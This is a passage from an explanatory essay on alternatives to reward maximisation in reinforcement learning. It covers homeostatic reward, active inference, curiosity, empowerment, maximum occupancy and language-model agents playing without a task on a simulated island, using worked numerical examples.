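These are best scores, which overstate the typical performance of a system that plays many games. Over 500 games, the controller averaged a little over 400 in Breakout and won at Pong by five or six points. It won every game 21–0 in a version of Pong that let it act on every frame. Gulrez and Mansell also cited an earlier experiment in which a perceptual controller balanced an inverted pendulum better than a standard method from optimal control.

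The comparison shows that a few feedback loops can replace a great deal of training if somebody already knows which variable to control. But the reinforcement learners had to learn from the screen and the score that the ball mattered, whereas Gulrez and Mansell gave their controller a routine for locating the ball and the paddle, and chose zero as the target distance between the two. They left reorganisation for future work, so the experiment provides no evidence that a perceptual controller could learn which variable to control.

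### Reward as a return towards the set point

A hungry animal also can't tell from an error signal alone where to find food. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that the body's set points define the reward, and that the animal then learns how to obtain it through reinforcement learning. They hoped this would also remove the circularity of saying that animals seek reward while defining reward as whatever animals seek.

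They described the body by several variables hᵢ, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point hᵢ*. The *drive* D measures how far the body is from all of its set points:

D = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m).

The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes, r = D(before) − D(after). With a single variable, n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose a robot's battery has a set point of 80%:

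| Change in charge | Squared distance before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 1600, 400 | 1200 |
| 60 to 80 | 400, 0 | 400 |
| 70 to 90 | 100, 100 | 0 |
| 80 to 100 | 0, 400 | −400 |

The same 20 points of charge can therefore earn a large reward, no reward or a penalty, while a fixed reward of +1 for reaching the charger can't vary in this way.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising these rewards is equivalent to staying near the set point, provided the agent discounts future rewards. Writing D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at successive steps, the return is

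(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change D₀, so the only way to get a higher return is to reduce the discounted sum of later deviations.

If the discount factor γ is 1, the drives between the first and the last cancel out. A robot that charges straight from 40% to 80% earns a total reward of 1600, and so does one that first lets its battery fall to 10%. With γ = 0.9, the first robot still earns 1600, but the second earns −3300 + 0.9 × 4900 = 1110. Discounting is usually used to keep sums finite, but here it makes the agent avoid dangerous detours.

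The learning half of the theory explains behaviour that a thermostat can't produce. Alcohol lowers body temperature. When experimenters gave animals a distinctive cue before each daily injection of alcohol, the fall in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day, they gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm up before there was any error to correct. In simulations by Keramati and Gutkin, a reinforcement learner acquired the same response because warming up early reduced the total deviation later.

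The theory needs more assumptions when the body takes time to register an outcome. Water and food take effect slowly, so the animal has to estimate their benefit as it swallows them. Keramati and Gutkin assumed that the animal bases this estimate on taste and the feel of food in the mouth. This explains the finding that food injected into a vein isn't rewarding, although it reduces the deficit. But to explain overeating, they had to add a reward for tasty food that doesn't depend on need, so reward is no longer just a return towards the set point.

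The exponents n and m also strongly affect the size of the reward. Suppose an animal has a food deficit of 3 and a water deficit of 4, and eats enough to remove the food deficit. If both exponents are 2, its drive falls from 5 to 4, so the reward is 1. If the animal weren't thirsty, the same meal would give a reward of 3. If m is 1 and n is still 2, the reward is 9 whether or not the animal is thirsty. Experiments could distinguish these possibilities, but until they do, the theory can fit a wide range of behaviour by adjusting the exponents.

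Homeostatic reinforcement learning needs no reward from outside the agent, but it still maximises a scalar reward. Its main contribution is an account of where an animal's reward might come from. For a robot, an engineer would still have to choose the set point of 80%.

### References that move

Sennesh, who objected that utility theory proves only that some reward function exists, has proposed a more physical alternative. Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues argued in *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control* (2021) that fixed set points don't suit a body whose needs change. When blood pressure rises at rest, a reflex slows the heart. If that reflex kept the same set point during a ball game, it would work against the higher pressure the muscles need. The brain has to change the set point, preferably before the muscles run short of oxygen. Physiologists call this anticipatory regulation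 *allostasis*.

In control theory terms, the body follows a *reference trajectory*, a desired course over time. A fixed set point is the special case in which the desired value stays constant. A delivery robot, for example, might need 90% charge at eight in the morning but only 30% by evening. If its set point were fixed at 90%, it would be below target all day and might abandon its round to recharge. If the reference fell from 90% to 30% over the day, the robot would be below target only when it drained its battery too fast, such as when a hilly route left it 5 percentage points short.

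Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 1* summarises Sennesh's proposal as minimising a distance from the best trajectory instead of maximising reward as if it were a substance. The two differ by more than a sign because a distance can't fall below zero. An agent on course therefore has nothing more to gain, whereas a robot that earns +1 for every visit to the charger can always earn more. The distance also has the physical units that Sennesh wanted. According to Sensorimotor AI, he had no objection to using reinforcement learning algorithms for tasks of this kind, such as minimising a thermostat's squared error in degrees.

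The formal model by Sennesh and colleagues follows the same approach. It starts with the S-shaped curve that relates blood pressure to the strength of the reflex. In their example, the curve is steepest at 100 millimetres of mercury, where the reflex responds most strongly to a change in pressure. They treated the slope of the curve as a probability density and used its logarithm as the score for each blood pressure. The score is highest at 100 and falls on either side, where the reflex responds less to a change.

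Their controller still has a value function, because it maximises the expected sum of future scores. But the scores come from a curve that physiologists can measure, not from an arbitrary reward.

The solution is hard to apply to most robot tasks. Physiology provides a curve for blood pressure, but nothing comparable exists for opening a drawer or tidying a kitchen, so an engineer would have to supply the reference. Sennesh describes working robots as layered systems in which reinforcement learning or logical reasoning chooses the task, model-predictive control plans the movement and classical feedback steadies the motors.

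### Prediction errors as the evaluation

A machine might do without set points by judging consequences only by how well it can predict them. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (Li, 2026) presents such an agent. It receives readings such as images, pain, energy and contact, but no reward, and no reading counts as good or bad in itself.

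The agent learns to predict its next readings. After each action, it records the size of its prediction errors over the next K steps, n₁ to n_K, and puts them into a fixed formula:

C = 1.35 (n₁ − n_K) − 0.38 × (average of n₂ to n_K) − 0.75 × max(0, n_K − n₁).

The score is higher when errors shrink over time than when they grow. Errors of 4, then 2, then 1 give 3.48, while the reverse order gives −7.44. The agent then subtracts the score it would have got by doing nothing. One network learns to predict this difference, and an ordinary method such as Q-learning maximises it.

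Li's agent therefore gets its evaluation from the formula. Randomly varying the weights left the best action unchanged in about 92% of cases, but reversing the signs changed it in every case. The choice that errors should shrink rather than grow thus provides this evaluation, as the sign of Wörgötter's reflex does. Li was clear that the agent has an internal evaluation, and claimed only that it gets no reward from its environment.

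The agent averaged a score of 243 at balancing a pole on a cart, compared with 81 for an agent that used the prediction error as a reward and 9 for one with no reward. In a simulated world with medicine and poison, the same increase in pain came to have a positive value in one visual context and a negative value in another. An anaesthetic reduced pain but had a negative value because of what followed. Agents that only tried to reduce their immediate errors chose the anaesthetic every time.

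But the simulation favoured the formula, because harmful actions in it led to errors that persisted or grew. If an agent predicted a harm perfectly, there would be no errors, and the formula could not mark the harm as bad. Comparing each action with doing nothing from the same starting point also requires a simulator or a good world model, because a real robot can't do both.

### Predictions that act as set points

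*Active inference*, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also starts from prediction, but its predictions include the agent's preferences. The agent has a *generative model*, a probabilistic account of how hidden states of the world produce the agent's observations. In the corridor, the model would specify which camera image to expect in each cell and which cell each move leads to.

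An agent's model might give a high probability to a room temperature of 20 °C. If the agent senses 16 °C, it can reduce the mismatch by changing its belief about the room or by turning on the heating. It should update its belief about the current temperature, but it has to keep the prediction of 20 °C fixed to continue heating. In this theory, "prediction" therefore means both what the agent thinks will happen and what it is built to bring about.

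In *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (2025), Parr, Ramstead and Friston argued that the brain produces movement by sending the spinal cord a prediction of how long a muscle should be. A reflex compares this with the actual length and contracts the muscle until the two match. The confidence of the prediction, called its *precision*, acts as the gain of the reflex. They suggested that some nerve pathways from the brain normally reduce this gain, which would explain why damage to those pathways makes reflexes too brisk when a doctor taps a tendon.

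This is very close to Powers's stacked loops, and Parr and colleagues considered the two theories largely compatible, although other contributors to the same journal issue disagreed. The theory is also close to homeostatic reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin pointed out that if the probability of finding an organism in a bodily state falls off as e^(−D), where D is the drive, then D equals, up to a constant, the *surprise* of that state (the negative logarithm of its probability). An animal that reduces its drive therefore also avoids states that are improbable for its species.

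To choose between plans, an active inference agent calculates the *expected free energy* of each one and prefers the lowest. A common form has two parts:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity.

*Risk* measures how much the observations the agent expects under a plan differ from those it prefers. If q(o) is the expected probability of observation o and p(o) its preferred probability, then

risk = Σ q(o) · ln( q(o) / p(o) ).

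*Ambiguity* is the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe if it knew the true state. A cell where the camera always shows the same picture has an ambiguity of 0. A dark cell where the camera shows either of two pictures with equal probability has an ambiguity of ln 2, or about 0.69. If two plans are otherwise equal, the agent will choose the one that avoids the dark cell. Rearranging the same sum makes the value of gaining information explicit.

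### Preferring a mixture

Preferences in active inference are probabilities, which makes them different from rewards. Suppose a robot's preferred observations are 90% charger and 10% hot plate. It can choose an action that certainly leads to the charger, or one that leads to the charger 90% of the time and to the hot plate otherwise. Risk equals the first column below minus the second:

| Action | Average of −ln p(o) | Uncertainty of the outcome | Risk |
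|---|---|---|---|
| Charger for certain | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 90% charger, 10% hot plate | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Hot plate for certain | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |

If the ambiguities are equal, the robot chooses the gamble because it exactly matches the preferred mixture. With the original rewards of +1 and −1, a reward maximiser would choose the certain charger, which averages 1, while the gamble averages 0.8. An agent that used ln p(o) as its reward would also choose the charger, since −0.105 is higher than −0.325. The active inference agent chooses differently only because of the uncertainty of the outcome, shown in the second column.

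The robot ranks the gamble above both of the outcomes it mixes. Independence, one of the five conditions for writing a preference as a reward, requires a mixture to rank between the outcomes it combines. No reward for reaching the charger or the hot plate can therefore reproduce the robot's ranking, so this kind of active inference departs from reward maximisation.

Whether the departure is useful depends on the task. A robot that should inspect two places in a ratio of nine to one might reasonably match a mixture. But someone who only wants the robot to recharge would not want it to visit the hot plate one time in ten to match its preferred distribution.

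The difference disappears when preferences become extreme. Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues analysed agents whose preferred probabilities are proportional to e^(βr), where r is a reward and β sets how strongly the agent prefers higher rewards. With β = 3 and the corridor's rewards, the preferred probability of the charger is 99.75%. The certain charger then has a risk of 0.002 and the gamble has a risk of 0.277, so the robot chooses the certain charger. It makes this choice whenever the preferred probability of the charger exceeds about 96%.

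As β grows without limit, the preferences also outweigh ambiguity, and Da Costa and colleagues showed that the agent can then choose the same actions as a reward maximiser. Their guarantee for standard active inference covers planning only one step ahead. For a newer version, which accounts for what the agent will learn and do later, the guarantee covers any finite number of steps.

Reinforcement learning has a version of this approach called *control as inference*. It adds a variable to the model that records whether the agent did well at each step. The probability of doing well is proportional to e^r, where r is the reward at that step. The agent assumes that it will do well and infers its actions from that assumption. Beren Millidge and colleagues compared control as inference with active inference and concluded that they differ mainly in where they encode value. Control as inference encodes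 it in the added variable, while active inference builds it into the probabilities of the observations.

At the Berkeley debates, Vafaii suggested that all the speakers' theories minimise some prediction error. Sennesh replied that any stable system can be described as descending some function. Describing a system this way therefore explains little until someone identifies the function and how the system computes it.

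Someone still has to choose the preferences when they are built into the model. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) lists as an advantage that a preference model avoids a separate layer of reward design. Removing that layer makes the mathematics more uniform, but an engineer who doesn't know what reward to give a kitchen robot is unlikely to know what probabilities to assign to every possible state of the kitchen.

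The choice also affects what agents learn. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), agents had to navigate a nine-cell grid. Those with preferences for intermediate steps as well as the destination settled on one successful route. Agents without the intermediate preferences drew different conclusions about which route they had taken, because they had to infer their past actions rather than observe them. Designers of reward functions face the same choice when they decide whether to reward progress towards a goal.

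### A car in a valley

The mountain-car problem is a standard test in reinforcement learning in which simple feedback fails. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The car must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A controller that only reduces the distance to the goal will drive forward and get stuck.

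In 2009 Friston and colleagues solved this problem without giving the agent a reward or a value function. They first placed the agent in a modified environment, with forces designed to carry the car to the goal and keep it there. The agent learned to predict this motion. When they moved the agent to the ordinary valley, it still predicted this motion and used the car's engine to make the predictions come true. It also coped with random pushes.

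The agent succeeded because its predictions covered the entire movement, including the part that leads away from the goal. In Sennesh's terms, the agent had a reference trajectory instead of a set point. Sennesh (2022) observed that early versions of active inference generally used probabilities for whole trajectories.

The experiment is good evidence that a machine can perform this task without estimating returns. But before the agent could learn to expect the right motion, the designers had to work out forces that produced it, which solved much of the problem in advance. Reinforcement learners usually get only a signal at the goal or a penalty for each step, and have to discover that going backwards helps. Friston later worked on this harder version, in which the designers specify only which states are attractive or penalised.

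### Neurons that play Pong

The best-known test of these ideas in living tissue used a simplified game of Pong. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, grew human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes stimulated the neurons in a pattern that indicated the ball's position. Activity recorded in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

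After each hit, the neurons received the same regular stimulation, at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. After each miss, they received four seconds of stimulation at random places and times. Friston co-wrote the paper, and his theory predicted that the neurons would reorganise their activity to make their input more predictable, which they could do only by hitting the ball.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining fifteen. Rallies became longer in the cultures that received both kinds of feedback. The controls included chips without neurons, cultures that got silence instead of feedback, and cultures whose game continued after a miss. None of these showed the same improvement. But the cultures never became good players, and most of their rallies remained short.

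The silent control makes it unlikely that the neurons improved merely by being active or receiving information about the ball, but it doesn't establish that predictability was the cause. The stimulation after a miss also lasted much longer and had a weaker rhythm than the stimulation after a hit, so the neurons may have responded to one of those differences. A stricter test would match the two in duration, strength and number of pulses, and vary only their predictability.

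In a 2023 reply, neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı objected mainly to Kagan and colleagues' use of the words "intelligence" and "sentience" for the cultures' behaviour. That dispute doesn't affect whether the neurons learned. The computer's programming matters more to the question of reward. The experimenters programmed it to distinguish hits from misses and respond differently to each, so the neurons received an outside signal that depended on success, though not a score. Even if predictability explains the result, the experimenters decided which behaviour would make the neurons' input predictable.

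### Recent results in machines

*Distributional Active Inference* (2026) cites studies in which active inference often performed about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. It adds that most practical active inference agents still depend on learned world models and explicit planning, so they share the weaknesses of other planners.

Success on such a benchmark doesn't show that an agent learned without a reward, because a programmer can turn the benchmark's reward into a preferred observation. For example, AXIOM, a 2025 system from the company VERSES, learned ten simple video games within 10,000 steps each, far fewer than most deep reinforcement learning systems need. It planned using ideas from active inference, but it received the games' rewards, learned to predict them and preferred plans with high predicted rewards. Its speed is evidence that a world model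 that represents a scene as separate objects helps an agent learn quickly, not that an agent can learn without reward.

*JAXbounce* (October 2026) comes closer to testing that claim. In this benchmark, an agent has to move to meet a falling ball, and its aim is expressed as a preference over observations instead of a reward. The paper reports results for more than 10,000 agents with varying noise levels, ball paths and planning horizons. It attributes the lack of progress on continuous movement partly to the absence of a common benchmark, which suggests that active inference is still far behind the methods that train robots by reward or from demonstrations.

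A simpler, long-standing objection to the theory is that an agent that prefers predictable observations could sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston's answer is that animals don't expect to live in dark rooms. Their models predict food, warmth and company, so an empty room would surprise them. This answer is consistent, but it means that the animal leaves the room because of its preferences, not because of prediction as such.

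An agent whose preferences are all satisfied has no reason to leave its current state. At the end of the Berkeley debates, the speakers designed an imaginary Mars rover, each adding one component. Sennesh gave it sensors for its temperature and battery, so that it would learn to move its solar panels into the light. Sensorimotor AI concluded that the rover would survive but would not know what to do.

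## Curiosity, control and play as motives for learning

Another speaker, Niels Leadholm, gave the imaginary rover a motive that doesn't depend on its battery. According to Sensorimotor AI, he wanted the rover to work out which actions would keep the most future options open. A reward for keeping options open is an *intrinsic reward*, which an agent computes from its own learning or influence on the world. Other intrinsic rewards are given for surprise, better predictions or distinct skills. They could lead a robot that has no task to gain experience that helps with later tasks.

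### Paying for surprise

Barto, Singh and Lewis traced artificial curiosity in reinforcement learning to Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. The simplest kind rewards the agent for its world model's prediction error:

r = ‖ predicted next observation − actual next observation ‖².

Training the world model then reduces the error, while the policy steers the agent toward places where the error is large. The agent therefore collects data where its model is poor and leaves once the model has improved.

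Suppose the robot's model of the corridor starts by giving all five cells the same probability of coming next, then updates its counts after each move. We measure the error as surprise, this time in bits (−log₂ p). The first move from cell 3 to cell 4 gives a reward of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. After ten such moves, the next one gives 0.45 bits, and after a hundred it gives 0.06. Once every move is predictable, the prediction error is zero everywhere and all policies have the same return, so the robot has no reason to prefer the charger to the hot plate.

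Some environments remain surprising to an agent for much longer. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents only on prediction error in 54 environments, including Atari games, Super Mario Bros., simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. They examined which encodings of the agent's observations let it perform well on curiosity alone.

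Curiosity can produce good play because many games send a player who loses a life back to the start, which the agent can already predict. Surviving leads to new screens, so a curious agent has a reason to stay alive even if it never receives the score. But this works because designers put new things in later levels to keep people playing. Curiosity would give no such help to a factory robot that should make the same weld a thousand times.

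Prediction error also fails when part of the environment is random. The usual example is a *noisy television*, a screen whose pictures the agent can never learn to predict. Suppose the corridor robot can stay in cell 2 and watch a screen that shows one of four pictures at random. Even with a perfect model, it would earn 2 bits of surprise at every step, while the rest of the corridor would eventually earn it nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching forever has a return of 20 bits, so it becomes the best policy. An encoder that ignores the pictures would solve this, but it would have to distinguish useless randomness from what the agent hasn't learned yet.

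### Paying for what the agent learns

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward *learning progress* instead of error:

r = error of the old model − error of the updated model,

with both errors measured on the same data. Once the robot has learned that the four pictures are equally likely, its surprise is 2 bits both before and after each update, so the television earns nothing. A variant called *compression progress* applies this to everything the agent has observed. If an improved model can describe the agent's history in 300 bits instead of 1,000, the improvement earns 700.

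Rewarding learning progress discourages an agent from watching the television, but it can also discourage the agent from practising a difficult skill. If the agent's predictions don't improve during its first thousand attempts, it gets no reward for continuing, even if the next hundred would have brought rapid progress.

*Information gain* rewards changes in what the agent believes about the world. Let q(w) be the probability the agent gives to a possible world w before an observation, and p(w) the probability afterwards. Then

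r = Σ p(w) · log₂( p(w) / q(w) ).

If the robot thinks the charger is equally likely to be on the left or the right, it gets a reward of 1 bit for finding it on the right. It gets no reward for seeing a random picture if it already knows how likely each picture is, because seeing one doesn't change any of the robot's probabilities. The expected free energy of active inference also includes information gain.

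### An alarm that may never ring

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, asked how well an agent would explore if it maximised such a reward perfectly. They imagined a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent switches the machine on, it must permanently choose one of two modes. In *inspection* mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display turns off. In *play* mode, the display stays on, but the agent doesn't learn in advance whether the alarm will ring. The agent can press buttons to change the digit on the display, but the digit's colour is random. In either mode, the agent can tell when the alarm rings.

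An agent that wants to learn about the machine should choose inspection. It already knows the rule for the display, so it can simulate what it would have seen in play mode. An agent that chose play can't work out what it would have learned from inspection, because however long the alarm stays silent, it could still ring later.

Viteri and colleagues proved that an agent rewarded for surprise chooses play whatever its discount factor. Each reading of the active display has a random colour, which adds 1 bit of surprise, although the agent learns nothing from it. A reward for rarely seen observations has the same effect if the agent adds up its rewards over at least 64 steps.

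Maximising information gain works better, because the agent then chooses inspection with any discount factor between 0 and 1. Without discounting, however, it has no reason to prefer inspection. Both modes earn a total of 2 bits on average, because the playing agent gradually becomes convinced during a long silence that the alarm will never ring.

The way of measuring a change in belief matters too. Viteri and colleagues considered 16 equally likely worlds, which differ in four yes-or-no facts. An agent can learn all four facts at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Adding up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities might seem a reasonable alternative to information gain, but it rewards the agent for learning less:

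| Reward | All four facts at once | Three facts, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of absolute changes in probability | 1.875 | 3 |

Learning one fact moves half of the total probability from the worlds it rules out to the worlds that remain, which counts as a change of 1. Three small updates therefore produce more reward than one large update.

Information gain can still be a good reward despite these failures. Viteri and colleagues proved that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive probability, total undiscounted information gain rises with every strict improvement in exploration. This result doesn't cover the alarm, because it could ring at infinitely many different times. The theory also assumes that the agent has found the best policy for its reward, so it doesn't predict how well a partly trained agent explores.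 Viteri and colleagues also designed an alternative objective, a version of which did better than a standard belief-based reward in 18 of 22 small numerical cases. But an earlier benchmark had found no wins, and they did not claim that their approach was better in general.

### Paying for control

An agent could also value its influence over what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure that would suit any species or robot, because the variables a body must regulate differ between species. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that having more moves available was usually an advantage.

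*Empowerment* is the largest amount of information that the agent could send to its own sensors through its actions:

E = max I( a₁, …, aₙ ; oₙ ).

Here a₁ to aₙ are the next n actions, oₙ is the observation after them, and I is their *mutual information*, the number of bits of information the observation gives about the actions. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. If the actions fully determine the result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results.

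From cell 3 of the corridor, two moves can take the robot to cell 1, 3 or 5, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In either end cell the run is over and the robot can't move, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

| Cell | 1 (hot plate) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (charger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step empowerment, in bits | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Three-step empowerment, in bits | 0 | 1.58 | 2 | 1.58 | 0 |

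A robot that seeks empowerment therefore avoids the charger as carefully as the hot plate, partly because reaching the charger ends the run. If the run continued after charging, and an empty battery left the robot unable to move, it would prefer to charge, provided it looked far enough ahead. The designer still influences what the robot values by choosing its sensors and how many steps ahead it considers.

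A noisy television adds nothing to empowerment unless the agent can control it, but control over something trivial counts as much as control over something important. On the alarm machine, empowerment is 1 bit whenever the next reading will come from an active display, because the agent can choose the digit. An agent seeking empowerment therefore keeps the display on and never finds out whether the alarm will ring. Klyubin and colleagues accepted a similar consequence for animals. If a creature in a dark place could produce a flash that it could see, empowerment would favour keeping the flash whether or not it was useful.

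At the Berkeley debates, Fritz Sommer called empowerment "too compulsive" to be a general principle. He gave the example of someone balancing a pole, who wants it to stay still, so their actions and sensations share little information. Tom Ringstrom replied that he knew no other information-theoretic measure that could explain how things become valuable in context, and Sommer partly conceded. Sommer's example seems weaker than his general point, because empowerment depends on what an agent *could* do rather than what it does. Balancing the pole can therefore preserve empowerment, since an agent can tip an upright pole either way but may be unable to lift a fallen one.

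In *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), Eysenbach and colleagues used mutual information to learn a set of skills. At the start of each run, the agent draws a random label z, which stands for a skill. It then maximises

I(s ; z) + H(a | s, z),

where I measures how much the agent's state s reveals about the skill it is using, and H is the *entropy*, or unpredictability, of its actions a. The first term makes the skills lead to different places, and the second keeps each one varied. With two equally likely skills in the corridor, the agent could learn to go left with one and right with the other. Reaching either end would reveal which skill it was using and earn 1 bit. Somebody who wanted a charged robot would then have to choose the skill that goes right, because the agent has no reason to value it more.

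### Occupying as many paths as possible

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, made the boldest claim about intrinsic motivation. They said that they were abandoning reward maximisation. In their *maximum occupancy principle*, the goal is to keep moving in as many different ways as possible, and food matters only because an animal that starves can't move. The return is

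R = − Σ γᵗ ln( π(aₜ | sₜ)^α · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)^β ),

where α and β set how much the agent values unlikely actions and unlikely transitions. On average, this is a discounted sum of the entropies of the agent's actions and of their results. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so death has a value of zero, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues described this as a built-in survival instinct.

In the corridor, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, the robot moves left or right with equal probability from cell 3. From cell 4, it moves onto the charger only about 3% of the time and otherwise returns to cell 3, because reaching the charger would leave it with no more choices. It avoids the hot plate equally strongly for the same reason.

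Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a simulation with four rooms, each containing a little food. The agent lost a unit of energy at every step, gained 10 when it ate, and could store up to 100. It received no reward for eating but had to eat to keep moving, and it came to occupy much of the space. In other simulations, agents balancing a pole appeared to dance, and prey played something like hide-and-seek with a predator.

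However, the paper calls the quantity to be maximised an "intrinsic" reward, adds it up into a return and solves a Bellman equation. It therefore abandons rewards for particular tasks, but not maximisation. One important difference from the standard model is that the reward depends on the agent's own policy. In cell 3, a robot that always goes left or always goes right gets no entropy from that choice, while one that flips a coin gets ln 2, or about 0.69. No fixed reward for the two moves could rank the coin flip above both, just as none could reproduce the active inference robot's preference for a mixture.

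The survival instinct also depends on the model's assumptions. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, argued that the agents' apparently purposeful behaviour relies on a survival constraint hidden in how the designers divide the system into actions and states. In the four-room simulation, the designers specified that an agent without energy can't move. If an empty battery instead left a robot drifting at random in the wind, an agent with a large β could find the drifting rewarding. Such an agent would also have a reason to watch the noisy television.

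### Whether a reward from inside is still a reward

Calling such agents "reward-free" is reasonable if reward means something a designer attaches to a particular outcome. Nobody has to decide that the charger is good, and the same formula can run in a vacuum cleaner or a walking robot. The reward can also change as the agent learns, whereas rewards in the standard model are fixed. The corridor robot got 2.32 bits for its first move from cell 3 to cell 4, but almost nothing for the same move later.

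Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, argued that it isn't useful to distinguish internal from external rewards, because all rewards are internal. Food doesn't contain a reward signal, so an animal's brain has to produce one. They therefore divided the environment into an external part and an internal part, where a critic computes the reward. The learner can treat this reward like one for winning a game. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, adopted the same division.

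This framework also allows a reward that changes with learning. According to the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), the state in the decision process becomes an internal state of the agent, which can depend on its earlier experience. If the state includes everything the robot has learned, its first and hundredth moves to cell 4 start from different states and can earn different rewards. As with storing the whole history in the state, the drawback is that the agent may never be in the same state twice.

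Singh and colleagues also suggested where intrinsic rewards come from. They thought that evolution made exploration and play pleasurable because these had helped animals reproduce. To test this idea, they separated an agent's *fitness*, which measures how well its life went, from the reward it learns from. The best reward function is then the one that leads to the highest average fitness F over many environments:

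r* = argmax average of F( life of an agent that learns from r ).

In the main experiment, a Q-learning agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes. When the agent opened a closed box, it had one step to eat the food inside before the food escaped. Every meal added 1 to the agent's fitness. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life.

Singh and colleagues searched about 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalised hunger less when a box was half open (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05), even when there was no food. The agent therefore learned to open boxes during the first half of its life, behaviour that looked like play, and could eat as soon as the food appeared. An agent with the best reward based only on meals still had to learn then that opening boxes led to food.

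The experiment shows how curiosity could develop through selection, and it provides evidence for both sides. The agent that played was still an ordinary reinforcement learner, with an internal reward instead of an external one. But rewarding the agent for meals, the experimenters' goal, did not produce the most meals. A designer who knows the goal may therefore still have to search for a different reward that helps the agent learn to achieve it. In this experiment, the search required a fitness measure and many simulated lives.

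### Thirteen agents on an island

With language models, researchers can leave an agent alone without giving it a formula for curiosity. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) used the coding assistant Claude Code, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to control a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received written descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects.

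Thirteen copies of the agent each spent 30 hours on the island with no assigned task, reward or human intervention, and the model's weights never changed. Every hour, the program restored the island and started a new session, but kept the files in which each copy had recorded its experiences and techniques.

The agents climbed hills, built towers, used the ring as a basketball hoop and tried bowling with the rock. One drew a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Another checked its record of 50 juggling catches, found that the catches had been too quick to be real, and tried again under stricter rules. Cloos and colleagues compared this behaviour with classical accounts of play, which emphasise self-imposed rules, varied repetition, make-believe and activity for its own sake, but they did not claim that the agents were having fun.

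They then gave each agent an hour for each of four tasks and compared the results with those of fresh copies:

| Task | After 30 hours | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Put objects on the island's highest point | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Build more than two towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 agents | 2 of 13 agents |
| Throw a block onto the highest point from below | 10 of 13 agents | Fewer than half |
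| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar | Similar |

Cloos and colleagues deleted particular notes to find out whether they had caused the improvement. The island had only enough cubes for two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough created more cubes. When they removed every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Another agent had discovered that jumping before a throw makes a block go higher, which the island's designers didn't know. Without that note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to get a block onto the highest point.

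Notes could also preserve mistakes. One agent wrote that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the experimenters deleted this note.

The deletions are strong evidence that the agents learned reusable facts and techniques without a reward during the 30 hours. The experiment doesn't show that unstructured play teaches more than practice, because no comparison group spent 30 hours on assigned tasks.

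The study also can't show that an agent would explore like this without earlier training on reward. Claude Opus 4.7 had been trained on human writing and with reinforcement learning before it reached the island. Its instructions in the main experiment described it as curious and easily bored, and told it to record what it learned. Cloos and colleagues argued that memorised examples couldn't fully explain the results, since the island was new and the agents did better on later tasks. Their argument is convincing for the trick with the rock, but the habit of inventing challenges and taking notes could still have come from the earlier training. Testing that would require a similarly capable model trained without any reward.

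## Language models that learn from what their actions caused

The agents on the island could improve by taking notes because the consequences of their actions reached them as text. Language models that do ordinary work also receive consequences as text, such as an error message after running a faulty program or the contents of the next page after clicking a button on a website. These texts often contain enough information to explain a failure, but the usual way of training language models by trial and error ignores most of it.

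### One number per attempt

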